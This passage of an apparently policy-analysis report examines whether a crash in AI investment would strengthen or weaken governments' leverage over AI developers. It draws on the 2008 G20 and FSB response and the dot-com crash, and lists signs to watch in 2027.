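| Dependent company, public money without conditions, half as many inspections | 14 | 2: refuses | 6: refuses |

The third row shows that a law that worked during the boom can stop deterring a company desperate for revenue. The real effect could be worse, because a company near bankruptcy can't pay a fine larger than its assets. Its managers may then decide to try one more risky release, since they gain if it succeeds and creditors bear much of the loss if it fails.

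Conditional public money reverses this in the fourth row. In 2009, for example, the United States made its rescue of General Motors conditional on a restructuring, and the chief executive resigned at the government's request. A government that rescued an AI developer could ask for access to unreleased models, outside audits and a deadline for reporting incidents. Its bargaining position would be strongest before it paid, or while it was paying in instalments that it could stop.

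If a government paid to save jobs and asked for nothing in return, the developer would have the cash but no added reason to comply. The fifth row also assumes that officials cut inspections to help the company recover, which leaves the developer less likely to comply than if the government had done nothing.

### Which effect would win?

If a fall in investment gave governments more leverage over developers, AI would not necessarily become safer. The effect would depend heavily on the US government, since an American developer would most likely turn to it for help. The current administration might attach conditions to a rescue, but its recent policy on contracts suggests that those conditions could require the developer to lift restrictions on military use instead of adding safety tests.

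Other governments would have a harder choice. Europe could keep its rules and accept losing some companies, or relax them to attract those still investing. Each government would know that others faced the same temptation. A forum could help by getting them all to promise not to compete by weakening safety rules, much as G20 leaders promised in 2008 not to raise new trade barriers. Such a promise would be soft law, but officials arguing against a weaker rule at home could cite it.

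Developers would also have to make cuts, and safety research that no law or customer requires would be easy to cut because it rarely brings in sales directly. A company might keep the staff who write legally required reports and dismiss those who study how future models could escape control. Business customers would resist some cuts, since a bank won't buy an agent it can't trust with its accounts. But they have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers.

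State-backed developers could gain market share because they don't depend on investors' confidence. Companies that release models for anyone to download might gain too, as customers looked for cheaper models. The Bank of England warns that people can more easily disable or remove the safeguards on downloadable models. A regulator can fine the company that released a model, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Leverage over a few large American developers would then apply to a smaller share of the models people use.

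A downturn would have a fairly clear safety benefit if developers could afford fewer large training runs, because governments and researchers would have more time to test each model and agree on standards. The benefit may be modest, since companies would still have the chips they had already bought and could keep improving their methods. Mergers would leave officials with fewer developers to inspect, but the remaining companies would be larger and harder to oppose politically.

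A credit squeeze seems more likely to weaken governments' leverage than to strengthen it. To use a rescue well, officials need to have conditions ready before a company asks for help and be willing to let the company fail if it refuses them. Relaxing a rule takes much less preparation. Governments could improve their chances of gaining leverage by agreeing now on what they would ask of any developer that received public money.

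### The 2008 crisis and the G20

The G20 is the strongest precedent for a crash changing a forum. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and two months later the G20's leaders met for the first time, in Washington. At their next summit, in London in April 2009, they created the FSB from a smaller body and gave the large developing economies seats on it.

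The FSB brings together authorities from 24 jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and standard-setting bodies. Its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. It can't fine a bank, and its recommendations aren't legally binding. They affect banks because national regulators turn them into domestic rules, and because the FSB checks what its members have done and publishes the results. The AI forums have few such ways of getting recommendations adopted or checking whether members have followed them.

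The comparison suggests that a shared shock can move a subject from ministers to leaders within weeks and can lead governments to fund a permanent body. It also helped that bank regulators had spent decades negotiating common rules in Basel and had specific proposals for leaders to approve. AI officials have less to offer, since governments have not yet agreed on what counts as a serious incident.

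However, the comparison with 2008 fails in an important way, because a crash in AI investment would give leaders no new evidence about biological weapons or loss of control. Reckless finance caused the 2008 crisis, so leaders reformed finance. An AI investment crash would also be a failure of finance, and leaders would sensibly respond with rules on borrowing, disclosure and banks' exposure to data centres. Probably only an accident or attack involving AI would raise biological weapons and loss of control in the same way.

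The United States called the 2008 G20 meeting and supported a stronger international watchdog, but it has spent its 2026 G20 presidency resisting new bodies for AI. A large bank's failure can stop people from being paid, whereas customers of a failed AI developer could often switch to another. Governments may therefore feel less pressure to act together, unless the developer's lenders are also in danger.

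### The dot-com crash and the UN's information summits

The dot-com crash is closer to AI in subject. Investors had put huge sums into internet and telecommunications companies, and the Nasdaq index fell by more than three quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. In those years the UN was preparing the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005.

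The dot-com crash didn't stop the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. Members of the UN's telecommunications agency had proposed the summit in 1998, during the boom, and the General Assembly endorsed it in December 2001, when many internet companies had already failed. After share prices fell, developing countries still wanted affordable connections, and governments still disagreed about American influence over the internet's system of names and addresses. This suggests that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could also continue after a fall in AI investment, since most of its members have little of that investment to lose.

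African governments led by Senegal wanted a fund to close the digital divide, but richer countries agreed only to a voluntary one, which raised little money. The crash may have contributed, though donors had also long been wary of creating new funds. In Tunis, governments set up the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly discussion that gave poorer countries a permanent place to talk but had no power to make rules.

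The crash also left behind useful fibre-optic cable. Telecommunications companies had laid far more than they could use, and internet firms later bought the spare capacity cheaply. Today's data-centre buildings and power connections might similarly outlast the companies that own them, but the chips would not stay useful for nearly as long as cable.

AI also differs in who controls it from the internet of 2003, which ran on open technical standards that no single company owned. The failure of a large website rarely created a security risk, but if a frontier developer failed, somebody would have to take charge of its unreleased models. A court selling the developer's assets would normally seek the highest price, and creditors might not care whether the buyer could protect the models from theft. None of the forums has agreed on what should happen in that case, although governments could decide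 before any developer is in trouble.

### Signs that would tell the outcomes apart

Several signs should appear in 2027. They are more useful together, because a single company can lose customers or miss a target for reasons specific to it.

| Sign | If leverage is weakening | If leverage is holding or growing |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of public loans or contracts | No safety conditions, or a demand to remove safeguards | Access for testers, audits, payment in stages |
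| Enforcement of existing laws | Delays and exemptions for companies in trouble | Inspections and fines continue |
| Developers' safety work | Staff cuts, fewer published reports, shorter tests | Budgets hold even as other spending falls |
| Market share | Moves to developers outside regulators' reach | Stays with companies that regulators can inspect |
| Draft of the Manchester Compact | General support for growth and stability | A deadline for reporting incidents and outside checks |

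The major technology companies' investment plans for 2027 should show whether a downturn has begun. A cut blamed on weak demand or expensive credit would be much more worrying than one blamed on late deliveries. If those companies keep investing while smaller data-centre operators can't borrow, the credit shortage is affecting only the dependent firms. If credit stays cheap but new models stop improving, the problem is technical.

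The FSB is due to publish its final work plan early in 2027. If the plan covers how AI companies borrow, as well as how banks use AI, financial regulators are taking the possibility of a crash seriously. The most informative document about safety would be the contract for the first large public rescue of a developer, because it would show what a government asked for when the company could hardly refuse.
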